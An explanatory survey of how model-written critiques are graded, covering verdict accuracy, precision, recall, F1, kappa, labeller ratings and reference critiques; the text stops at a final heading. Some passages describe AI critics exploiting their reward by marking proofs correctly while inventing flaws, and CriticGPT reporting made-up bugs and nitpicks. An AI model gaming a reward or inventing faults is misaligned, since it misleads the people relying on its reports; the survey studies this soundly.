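# Evaluating the quality of model-written critiques, and the circularity of model graders

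## What it means to grade a critique

A critique is free text that points out what is wrong with a piece of work and why, such as a referee's report on a paper or a teacher's note in the margin of an exam. Language models now write critiques of proofs, program code, essays and the answers of other models. Judging the quality of these critiques is harder than checking a model's arithmetic, where each problem has one answer. Two competent critics of the same essay may raise different objections in different words, and an incompetent critic may sound much like either of them.

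A critic, which can be a model or a person, reads the work and writes the critique. The critique may hold one criticism or several, and it usually comes with a verdict, the bare judgment that the work is right or wrong. A grader, again a model or a person, then scores the critique. Graders make mistakes as well, so researchers test them, mostly by comparing their scores with those of experts. Such a test is a meta-evaluation. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CriticEval*, built the whole chain for nine kinds of task. Models answered questions, four models wrote feedback on the answers, and three human experts scored the feedback. The models under test then had to score the same feedback, so that the team could see how close they came to the experts. (One can go on to ask who tests the experts, a regress that starts to matter once critics are as good as the people checking them.)

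The simplest use of a score is to compare critics, as Lan and colleagues did when they ranked 35 models. Training is a more demanding use, because a critic under training will exploit whatever the score leaves out. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They trained a critic to give mathematical proofs a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it according to how close its mark came to an expert's. The reward didn't depend on the faults the critic reported, so a critic could mark a flawed proof correctly, make up the flaws, and still receive the full reward. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the reported flaws are real and justify the mark, and multiplied its score into the reward. The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as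 before. The 0.96 should be read with some caution, since it comes from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward.

People also need the score to decide whether to rely on a critic. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues let their models label new proofs without human annotators. That is sensible only if someone has good evidence about the quality of the critic's reports.

### Three critiques of one calculation

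Suppose a solver is asked for the average speed of a car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h. The solver answers in four steps. Step 1 states the distances, and step 2 finds the times, 2 hours and 1 hour. Step 3 gives the average speed as (30 + 60)/2 = 45 km/h, and step 4 uses that result. The right answer is 120 km divided by 3 hours, or 40 km/h. The solver went wrong in step 3 by weighting the two speeds equally, even though the car spends twice as long at the lower one.

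Now take three critiques, each with the verdict that the solution is wrong.

- Critique A: step 3 is wrong, because average speed is total distance over total time, which gives 40 km/h.
- Critique B: step 2 is wrong, because the first leg takes half an hour and not 2 hours.
- Critique C: step 3 is wrong, because 30 + 60 is 80 and not 90.

Only critique A is good. Critique B contains an invented fault, and critique C identifies the right step but gives a false reason. But all three score the same on verdict accuracy, the share of cases in which a critic's verdict is right. A finer scale can separate them. *MMPCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models object to flawed inputs, awards 2 points for a diagnosis that identifies the actual error, 1 for a relevant one that misses the root cause, and 0 for an unrelated one. On that scale, A would get 2, C probably 1, and B 0.

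Critics like B and C are common. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, asked graduate students in science and engineering to read critiques that the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques had a right verdict and were still poor, typically because they missed the true error or reported an error in a sound step. So nearly a third of the right verdicts came with bad reasons. The students also rated 14.6% of the critiques as high-quality despite a wrong verdict, but in those cases the protocol had them check only whether the analysis contradicted its own verdict, so a critique could be rated high-quality if its analysis and verdict were wrong in the same way.

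A model choosing the better of two responses can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict can come with a flawed critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this task with solving mathematics problems, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number. In mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. In the two-way choice, the rate at which a right preference came with a flawed critique was 26.10% for gemini-2.5-pro and 33.62% for claude-3.7-sonnet. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the team counted a critique as flawed when it differed too much from a human's critique of the same pair, and some of the differing critiques may have been sound.

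Newer models still have this problem, some more than others. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 machine-written, university-level proofs that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts', so about a quarter of its correct rejections were not for the right reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell by only about three points when reasons counted, so its correct rejections were mostly for the right reasons. The gap between the two models was 35 points on verdicts alone and 20 points when reasons counted.

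Checking whether a critique's reasons fit its verdict doesn't catch bad critiques. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for model graders in six languages, human annotators found the reasons for wrong verdicts just as consistent with those verdicts as the reasons for right ones. Critique B's reason also fits its verdict, since the solution would be wrong if the first leg had taken half an hour.

### Precision, recall and agreement

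To grade the reasons, one can count statements. Precision is the share of what a critique says that is correct. Recall is the share of the real flaws that it covers, or, where nobody has a full list of flaws, the share of the points in a reference critique, meaning a critique that serves as the standard. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, defined the two in this way and combined them into one number, the F1 score:

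F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A longer critique of the average-speed solution might make five statements: step 3 is wrong; the mean of the speeds ignores the longer time on the slow leg; the trip is 120 km long; it takes 3 hours; and the average speed is 36 km/h. Four of the five are true, so precision is 0.8. If the reference critique makes four points (step 3 is wrong, the mean ignores the longer time on the slow leg, the right answer is 40 km/h, and step 4 carries the error forward), the longer critique covers two of them, so recall is 0.5. F1 is then 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. F1 is used because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A critic that makes one safe, correct remark and omits nine other flaws has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

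Some researchers use recall alone. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of human experts' reasons that a model also gave. In one case, the task was to choose between two sets of short advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts gave four reasons for their choice, including that the worse set left out the product's name and broke the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the right set, but o3 matched three of the experts' reasons, a recall of 0.75, while o3-mini matched none. It had praised the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. Because a critic can raise its recall by listing every conceivable fault, the team held every model to a list of the same length and let each reason match at most one of the experts'.

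Counting statements cannot account for differences in their importance, whatever formula is used. To address this, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) has human raters separately score the proportion of a critique that is correct and its strength as an objection. Adding a badly wrong claim to a good critique will usually lower the correctness score without changing the strength score.

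Papers also differ in what they mean by F1. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong and colleagues use it for the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones. For GPT-5.5, these are 78.9% and 73.3% when only the verdicts are graded, which gives an F1 of 76.0. This F1 does not measure the share of true statements in a critique.

Precision, recall and F1 describe a critique, but testing a grader requires a measure of how well its scores agree with an expert's. When the scores lie on a scale, the usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an expert gives four critiques 9, 6, 4 and 2 points, and a grader gives them 7, 8, 5 and 3, swapping the top two. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. The squared differences in rank (1, 1, 0 and 0) add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Pearson's correlation, which uses the points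 themselves, is 0.82. Kendall's tau compares pairs, and with five of the six pairs in the right order and one reversed, it is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because the result depends on the formula, figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same one. In *CriticEval*, GPT-4-turbo's scores for feedback had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the experts' scores, and GPT-3.5-turbo's had 0.29. These correlations don't reveal a constant bias, so a grader that matches the expert except for giving every critique three points too many still gets a 1.

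For scores that are categories, such as sound and unsound, the obvious measure is the percentage of agreement, and it can mislead badly. Imagine 100 critiques of which an expert finds 80 sound. A grader that passes everything without reading it agrees with the expert 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

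κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

For the grader that passes everything, chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. Suppose another grader calls 80 of the 100 critiques sound, and the expert agrees on 70 of those and on 10 unsound ones. Raw agreement is again 80%, but chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. *MMPCBench* reports a kappa of 0.71 and 78% agreement with human annotators for its panel of three model graders, on 180 samples. If both figures describe the same ratings, chance agreement was about 24%, roughly what four equally common categories would produce. With two equally common categories, 78% agreement would give a kappa of 0.56.

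### What a score can rest on

All these formulas need a way to decide which statements are true and which flaws are real. This can be a person's judgment, a reference text, a label that a program can check, or the effect of the critique on the work.

A person who judges a critique directly can recognise a good objection that nobody foresaw, but may also reward one that merely sounds well supported. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, listeners preferred one model's explanations to another's, often because the preferred explanations seemed to cite evidence from the audio, but this preference appeared mainly in cases where verdicts were wrong. One remedy is to make the critic attach something checkable. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and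 counts it as valid if a chosen verifier upholds it within a fixed budget of effort. For critique A, the witness would be the division 120/3. This definition makes validity depend explicitly on the verifier, so the same true criticism may no longer count as valid if the verifier is weaker or the budget is smaller.

Grading against a reference text is much easier, but it penalises sound criticisms that the text's writer did not think of. When Kong and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare critiques with the experts' analyses, it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. Working as a critic without those analyses, the same model rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object that resemblance to a reference is the wrong test, since a critique can resemble the reference and still rely on unsupported claims. They instead score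 whether the stated reasons are sound, whether they cover the issues that matter, and whether they are enough to support the verdict. Models do much of this checking without an expert's text, so the scores reflect the models' own mistakes, including any that the critic shares.

Labels are easy to use and a program can compare them instantly, but a critic can match the label for a bad reason. How many flawed critiques pass depends on how much the label records. Critiques A, B and C all pass if it records only that the solution is wrong. If it records that the first error is in step 3, B fails but C still passes.

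A critique's effect is in a way the most natural basis for grading it, since people mostly want critiques in order to improve something. Tang and colleagues have the critic correct the solution after criticising it, then check the corrected answer. But the correction can succeed without the critique's help. A strong model can ignore its own objections and solve the problem afresh, which the team tried to prevent through its instructions. A false criticism can also lead to the right answer by luck. For example, someone who believes critique C will replace the 90 in step 3 with 80, divide by 2, and get 40 km/h.

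## Labellers' ratings of model-written critiques

The most direct way to grade a critique is to ask someone whether it is good. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did this at OpenAI with hourly-paid contractors as labellers. The critiques were of summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Labellers wrote more than 6,000 of these summaries on over 2,000 passages, and the team trained language models to imitate them. Labellers then wrote critiques of the models' summaries, and the team trained the models to imitate those too. One passage was about a quiet king named Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game.

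### Helpful or not

For each summary, the labellers saw between 8 and 16 model-written critiques. They marked a critique as helpful if it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming, and as not helpful otherwise. The team collected nearly 47,000 of these ratings.

A yes-or-no rating is quick to give, but it treats all legitimate shortcomings alike. In a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, the model had written "principals" for "principles", and a labeller marked three critiques as helpful that only corrected the spelling. A critic could therefore get good ratings without pointing out factual errors. To check for this, the team sometimes asked labellers which critiques were clearly and unambiguously helpful, and sometimes asked them to rate severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level supposed to be about twice as severe as the one before.

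Labellers also compared pairs of critiques, and agreed on which was better about 75% of the time, a kappa of about 0.5 given chance agreement of 50%. They agreed no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. This is a problem for the project's assumption that a critique is easier to evaluate than the work it criticises. But the summaries were fairly easy to judge, and the assumption may hold better for harder work.

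Saunders and colleagues then compared their model's critiques with those written by humans and by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model not specifically trained to write critiques. They used only summaries in which a human had already found a flaw. Labellers judged the trained model's critiques helpful more often than InstructGPT's, but substantially less often than the humans'. The choice of summaries probably favoured the humans somewhat, because it excluded any summary whose flaws only a model would have noticed.

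Labellers found critiques from larger models helpful more often. This held even when each model criticised its own summaries, although the larger models' summaries were harder to fault. The share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest.

### Planted flaws

Labellers can miss flaws in a summary. To find out how much they miss, Saunders and colleagues asked some labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a serious, hard-to-detect flaw, and a critique exposing it. Other labellers then listed every flaw they could find. Half worked alone, and half saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

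Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those with the model's critiques found it 45% of the time (both ±5 points). The texts were long and labellers were told to read only as much as necessary, so more patient readers would presumably have done better. Still, a labeller who misses nearly three quarters of the planted flaws can't reliably notice when a critique misses them too, and will tend to overrate the critique's recall.

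The help didn't make labellers noticeably more credulous about the model's suggestions. The writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid, and they accepted 73% of those from labellers working alone and 71% of those from labellers with help. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. More than a quarter of the criticisms were invalid in either case, at least according to the person who had written the summary.

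The critiques also lowered labellers' ratings of ordinary model-written summaries. Labellers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries and rated them an average of 5.6 out of 7. With the model's critiques, they found something to criticise in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Nobody had planted flaws in these summaries, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some of the extra criticisms were unimportant. They also warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

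### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

The team also used these ratings to ask whether a model can explain the flaws it can detect. Besides writing summaries and critiques, the models had learned to act as discriminators, which estimate whether a summary contains any flaw. If a model can identify a poor summary but cannot write a critique that shows why it is poor, its critiques leave out something it has, in some sense, detected.

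The team put the three abilities on one scale by having a model write two summaries for the same question and measuring the quality of three choices.

- G, for generating, is the quality of a summary taken without any selection.
- D, for discriminating, is the quality of whichever summary the discriminator rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- C, for critiquing, is the quality of the summary that comes off better after the model has criticised both and a human has judged whether each criticism is valid and how severe it is.

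One measure of quality was the win rate against the first summary, which makes G 0.5 by definition. With two summaries, a perfect chooser would reach 0.75, because the better summary is the first one half the time, which counts as half a win, and the second one half the time, which counts as a full win. For N summaries, the limit is 1 − 1/(2N). If D were 0.62 and C were 0.58, selecting with the model's critiques would raise the win rate by 0.08 over no selection, and the gap between discriminating and critiquing would be 0.04.

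Both D and C were higher than G, except on tasks that the models couldn't do at all. In summarisation, D was also higher than C, and the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean that even their large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. They repeated the measurement on artificial tasks where a program could check every answer and every critique. D was again higher than C for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model must make each variable true or false so that a logical formula holds. C was higher than D for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions.

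The measure itself can push the gap in either direction. C includes a check by a human or a program, so a critic can guess at a flaw and lose nothing if the guess is wrong, whereas the discriminator has to rely on its own estimate. This raises C. On the other side, a discriminator might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries often have faults, and mark a summary down without having detected any particular flaw. In that case D exceeds C even though the critique has left nothing out. For summarisation there is the further problem that labellers supplied the standard of quality, and the planted flaws had shown how much they miss. (Whether a critique leads to a better answer is a different test, which the team also tried.)

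### A separate mark for each fault

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic named CriticGPT to find bugs in Python code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Their labellers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six points, with 4 for "unsure". To explain why they asked for several ratings, the researchers compared two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, and the other makes two trivial complaints, both true. With a single helpfulness rating, a labeller would have to weigh these strengths and faults against each other, and the rating would not show how they did so.

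| What the labeller rated | A mark of 1 | A mark of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the critique points out a bug known in advance | Missed it | Included it |
| Whether it covers all clear and severe problems | Some are missing | All are there |
| Whether it contains at least one nitpick | No | Yes |
| Whether it contains at least one invented problem | No | Yes |
| How concise it is | Very wordy | Very concise |
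| How good it is compared with the other critiques | The worst | The best |

Labellers saw four critiques of the same code side by side and didn't know who or what had written them. The team preferred to show the critiques together because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across many separate ones. For the overall mark, the team asked labellers to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks.

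One of the published critiques shows why it helps to give a critique several marks. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are in the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code only tested whether the path started with those characters, so it would also have accepted a file in "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this bug, but it also criticised the function for opening files only for reading and ignoring "potential use-cases needing write", although nobody had asked for those. A labeller could give full marks for catching the bug and still record the other criticism as a nitpick.

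The marks for nitpicks and invented problems show only whether a critique contains at least one. A critique that reports nine real bugs and one invented bug therefore gets the same mark for invention as a critique that reports only an invented bug, so we can't calculate a critique's precision from these marks.

### Agreement with and without a known bug

In much of the data, the labellers rating a critique saw a description of a bug that was already known. For one set, contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They had access to a model critic and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The other set contained bugs that labellers had already noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers.

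McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on the individual marks with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Labellers agreed significantly more on whether the critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or contained an invented problem. They had an answer key for the known bug but had to rely on their own judgment of the code for the other marks.

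Labellers also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer and nobody had specified a bug. They agreed significantly more when the code had an inserted bug with a description. The two cases differed in the code as well as in the information about it, and part of the disagreement may have arisen because the ordinary answers hadn't been selected for clear, well-described bugs.

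Grading against a known bug has the same drawback as grading against any reference text, because a critique that finds a different but equally real bug gets no credit. A critic trained on such data can also learn to look only for the kinds of bug that people insert. McAleese and colleagues saw signs of this in CriticGPT, which learned during training to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They also found that contractors typically gave higher marks than independent labellers did to critiques made from the contractors' own bug descriptions, so for the final evaluation they made sure that nobody rated their own work.

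### Found bugs against invented ones

Labellers preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in over 80% on inserted bugs. Yet they recorded far more nitpicks and invented problems in the models' critiques than in the human ones. The models also found more bugs, and the labellers evidently gave this more weight in their overall ratings.

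Finding and inventing tend to go together. The more claims a critique makes, the better its chance of including any given bug, and also of including something false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. They controlled the balance with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

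r + λh

where r is the overall rating that a reward model (a model trained to predict labellers' ratings) expects for the critique, h is the number of passages in the code that the critique flags, and λ is a bonus for each flagged passage. Suppose that one candidate flags two passages and has an r of 1.0, while another flags five and has an r of 0.7. The longer critique wins if λ is above 0.1. By changing λ the team could move CriticGPT from an average of two flagged passages to five. This brought more complete critiques along with more nitpicks and invented bugs. They didn't know which setting would be best for people who use the critiques to evaluate code.

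People and models together did better than this trade-off would suggest. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or add comments, the result contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than the model's critique alone and was about as comprehensive. But anyone who looked only at labellers' overall preferences would have missed this improvement. On naturally occurring bugs, labellers preferred the joint critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons, which is slightly below CriticGPT's 62.8% and within the margin of error.

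### Length and fluency

Raters may also score a critique higher just because it is longer. In McAleese and colleagues' training data for code with inserted bugs, the models' critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the human ones 126. Length can't explain all of the models' advantage with raters, because their critiques also caught more bugs. The team thought contractors caught fewer mainly because their reviews were short, even though they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each. The team also warned that preferences depend partly on style and may overstate how good the models are.

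Researchers separated the effect of length from that of content by padding human-written critiques at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomised trial that used original and padded versions of ten referees' reviews, each of a different paper, and 458 evaluators who were reviewing or overseeing reviews of other papers. According to the journal version, *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, the researchers padded each review by repeating its summary in other sections, restating headings at the start of text boxes, and writing out the text of multiple-choice answers. The evaluators rated the longer versions higher although the information was the same, according to *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025). These evaluators knew the field, and a careful reader could have recognised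 the padding. Ten reviews are a small sample, but I expect paid labellers who know less about the subject to be at least as susceptible.

Recipients of reviews are biased too, since authors at the same conference were more likely to call a review helpful if it recommended accepting their paper. This matters for studies that ask recipients to grade the feedback they get. In *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), test-takers rated human and ChatGPT feedback on their own answers for persuasiveness and usefulness, each on a five-point scale. The researchers randomised the order and didn't say which feedback was whose, which keeps prejudice about the source out of the ratings. But neither scale measures whether the feedback is correct, and a convincing false criticism would score well for persuasiveness.

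Other recent studies give weaker evidence that length affects ratings, or point the other way. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) had human raters score 360 pieces of feedback from teaching assistants and a language model. Average length and average rating correlated at 0.498, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Those two numbers imply about ten data points, presumably one for each author of feedback, and with ten points a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The study therefore can't rule out a sizeable effect. Even a significant correlation would not have proved a bias towards length, since the longer feedback may have been better.

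Learners seem to give less weight to the length of feedback than language models do. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared their ratings and found that models often rated feedback higher than learners did when it laid out detailed procedures or everything needed to reach the right answer. But the researchers chose these cases based on the models' ratings, so the result doesn't show that learners have no preference for length.

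Clear writing can also make people prefer a critique, up to a point. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) asked computer science students to choose between comments from a small language model, a large one and a human. In one group, 61.25% preferred the small model's comments, 23.75% the human's and 15% the large model's. The students rated the small model's comments higher for readability and overall quality, and the study attributes the quality ratings to clarity and structure. In another group, all seven respondents preferred the comments from their instructor, who had spent a lot of time fitting them to each student's needs. Seven is a very small sample, but the result suggests that readers who know the work well, as these students knew their own, can value specific comments over polished ones.

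Labellers who haven't studied the work have less basis for questioning a fluent critique. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of feedback on fiction, three annotators judged each piece of model-written feedback. Each annotator had to read the story and write their own feedback before seeing the model's.

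## Scoring against human-written reference critiques

Feedback that people write before they see the model's, as the annotators in *Help Me Write a Story* did, can also serve as a standard. A grader can then compare the model's critique with a reference critique by someone who has studied the work, instead of judging it from scratch. Researchers collect pieces of work that contain flaws and write a reference critique of each, or edit a draft of one. They give the grader the work, the reference critique and the model's critique, and the grader scores how well the two critiques match.

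Programs that match critiques by counting shared words do it badly. ROUGE-L, for example, scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) applied it to machine-written reviews of papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences, with the referees' reviews as the reference. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.4, human referees 17.5 and GPT-5.2 12.5. When GPT-5-mini graded the same reviews for content and clarity, GPT-5.2 got 4.5 out of 5, the referees 3.6 and Llama-3.1-8B 2.9. (The grader and GPT-5.2 are from the same company, which may have helped GPT-5.2 a little.) Valid criticisms can be worded so differently that matching them requires understanding what they mean.

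### How CriticEval got its references

*CriticEval*, the 2024 benchmark by Lan and colleagues, tests how well a model can criticise one answer (feedback), criticise two answers and choose the better one (comparison), rewrite a faulty answer (correction), and score another model's feedback (meta-feedback). It covers nine kinds of task: translation, general chat, question answering, summarising, harmful requests, mathematics solved in words, mathematics solved by writing a program, coding with the results of running the code, and coding without those results.

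The team took about 100 inputs for each kind of task. In mathematics and coding, they kept only questions that some models with 70 billion parameters had failed, since easy questions produce few flawed answers. Models of varying strength then answered, GPT-4 proposed quality ratings for the answers, and human annotators corrected them. The team used the corrected ratings to pick answers of low, medium and high quality.

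GPT-4-turbo drafted every reference critique, and people then reviewed and revised the drafts. For mathematics and coding, the model was given the correct answer. One reference critique evaluates a model's answer to a question about how to make escargot. The answer was to put the snails in a container, cover them with a damp cloth and refrigerate them overnight. According to the reference critique, this is not how to make the dish, and the answer should have covered cleaning the snails, the ingredients and the cooking.

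Annotators revised 25% of the feedback, 35% of the comparisons and 48% of the corrections. If these rates count whole critiques, GPT-4-turbo wrote about three quarters of the feedback references and a human approved them unchanged. Lan and colleagues chose this method partly to save money. An earlier project had paid $8 per critique, and at that rate writing all 3,608 from scratch would have cost nearly $29,000. They had also found in a trial that people writing from scratch sometimes missed obvious or severe problems.

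The team concedes that the model's drafts influenced the annotators who edited them in open-ended tasks such as chat. Someone who has just read a plausible list of flaws is probably less likely to look for another one. If so, the reference will also leave out any flaws that the model missed.

The grader, again GPT-4-turbo, scored each critique from 1 to 10. Its instructions set the reference at 8, so a critique could score higher than the reference. GPT-4-turbo's feedback scored 7.84 and GPT-3.5-turbo's scored 5.21. Since GPT-4-turbo had also drafted the references and done the grading, its feedback may have scored highest partly because it resembled the references.

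### Grades with and without the reference

To find out how much the reference helps, Lan and colleagues had four models score feedback with and without it, and correlated the scores with those of human experts. These are the results on the development set, which is separate from the test set:

| Grader | With the reference | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
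| Claude-instant-1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Humans averaged 0.79, so the reference closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4-turbo and humans. The other three models remained poor graders even with the reference.

With references, GPT-4-turbo's correlations came closer to the human averages on corrections (0.82 against 0.87) and comparisons (0.70 against 0.77). In this second test the human graders followed the same protocol as the model, so they presumably also treated the reference as an 8. If so, the correlations would show that GPT-4-turbo uses a reference much as people do, but not whether the reference had missed anything, because the model and the human graders would both have relied on it.

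Agreement also depended on the task. Averaged over all the models tested, the correlation with the experts' scores for feedback was 0.23 in mathematics and coding but only 0.03 in the other five tasks, even though the models had the reference. Many of these models were weak, so the averages are poor evidence about GPT-4-turbo. But one would expect this difference if a faulty calculation allows only a few sound criticisms while a chat reply allows many, most of them missing from any single reference.

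Later evidence on the same comparison is more limited. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to tasks with images and also set the reference at 8, but it supports using a reference with a worked example and doesn't compare correlations with human scores. GPT-4o wrote the references after being given the right answers. Several critics scored above the reference on average, including Gemini-2.5-pro (8.5) and Claude-3.7-sonnet (8.1). They may have written better critiques than GPT-4o, but scores also rose with length. Qwen2.5-VL-32B beat the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 8.2 to 6.9, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its longer critiques. Lan and colleagues had found no sign that GPT-4 favoured longer critiques when it had their concise references, so how well a reference protects against length bias probably depends on the reference and the grader.

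The closest recent test is about grading answers rather than critiques. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared 11 openly available models as graders. Pairs of models agreed 81.4% of the time with a reference answer and 76.6% without one, and their average accuracy was also higher with a reference. In a smaller study of deliberately difficult cases, human-edited references also improved the strongest commercial graders.

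### Why a reference helps a weak grader

Suppose the reference is critique A of the average-speed solution, which correctly places the error in step 3. Critique B wrongly places it in step 2, in the time for the first leg. Without a reference, a grader has to work out that 60 km at 30 km/h takes 2 hours before it can reject B. With the reference, it only has to notice that the two critiques name different steps, which takes reading comprehension but hardly any physics. This would explain how gpt-oss-120b could be a poor critic but a good matcher in Kong and colleagues' study.

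The grader still needs some knowledge. A critic could object that the solver should have used the harmonic mean of the two speeds. For two legs of equal length, this is the same criticism as A and gives the same 40 km/h, but a grader unfamiliar with the term might treat it as a mismatch.

Weak graders should therefore gain the most, as long as they can tell whether two texts make the same point. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, the smaller models gained more than the larger ones. But in *CriticEval*, the weakest grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, gained almost nothing, perhaps because it was too weak even to do this matching. That result is also imprecise, since the grader's correlation with the reference was 0.17 on the development set and 0.29 on the test set.

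A grader can also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the right answer in a reference with a wrong one and asked models to grade by it. Reliability fell sharply across a broad set of graders, which followed their own beliefs when these conflicted with the reference. Common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. The experiment used factual questions and deliberately wrong references, but a grader of critiques faces a similar conflict when it believes a step is sound and a correct reference reports an error there. It may then mark down the critic that found the error. A weak grader can't easily supply the missing knowledge by writing its own reference, either. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that, in grading answers, using a self-written reference ties a grader's judgments more closely to its own skill at the task.

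### When the reference is incomplete

The main fault of the method is that it penalises sound criticisms missing from the reference, and the effect can be large.

Suppose the reference lists 4 flaws and a critic raises 5 criticisms. Two match the reference, two identify real flaws that the writer of the reference missed, and one is false. Precision against the reference is 2/5, or 0.4, while true precision is 4/5, or 0.8, because scoring against the reference counts the two additional valid criticisms as errors.

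The fault can also reverse the ranking of two critics. Suppose the work contains exactly six flaws, the four in the reference and the two that only the first critic found. A second critic raises just two criticisms, both in the reference.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic, against the reference | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Second critic, against the reference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
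| First critic, against all six flaws | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Second critic, against all six flaws | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The second critic scores clearly higher against the reference, although it found half as many flaws. Training a critic on such a score would push it towards saying little and repeating the usual objections. The problem also gets worse as critics improve, because a better critic finds more flaws that the writer of the reference missed.

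A reference list can still be incomplete when evaluators plant the errors themselves, because the work may already contain others. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports precision against 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work, and acknowledges that a critic gets a false positive for correctly pointing out a defect that was already there. Human readers can't be relied on to complete the list, since Saunders and colleagues' labellers missed many planted flaws.

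Peer review shows how selective human critics can be. Deng and colleagues sorted the comments on 3,900 conference papers into 23 categories, such as experiments, writing and comparisons with earlier work. A single referee commented on 5.1 categories on average. Machine-written comments in categories that no referee had covered got systematically lower scores. Deng and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the reference, but some of those comments may have been weaker, since referees may skip a category when there is little to criticise.

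One response is to stop measuring precision. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, reports only how many of the reference's findings each reviewer recovers, because an unmatched comment may be valid. This avoids a misleading precision score, but it doesn't penalize a critic for adding false criticisms. The other responses try to repair the reference or to check the criticisms it doesn't cover.

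### Combining several references

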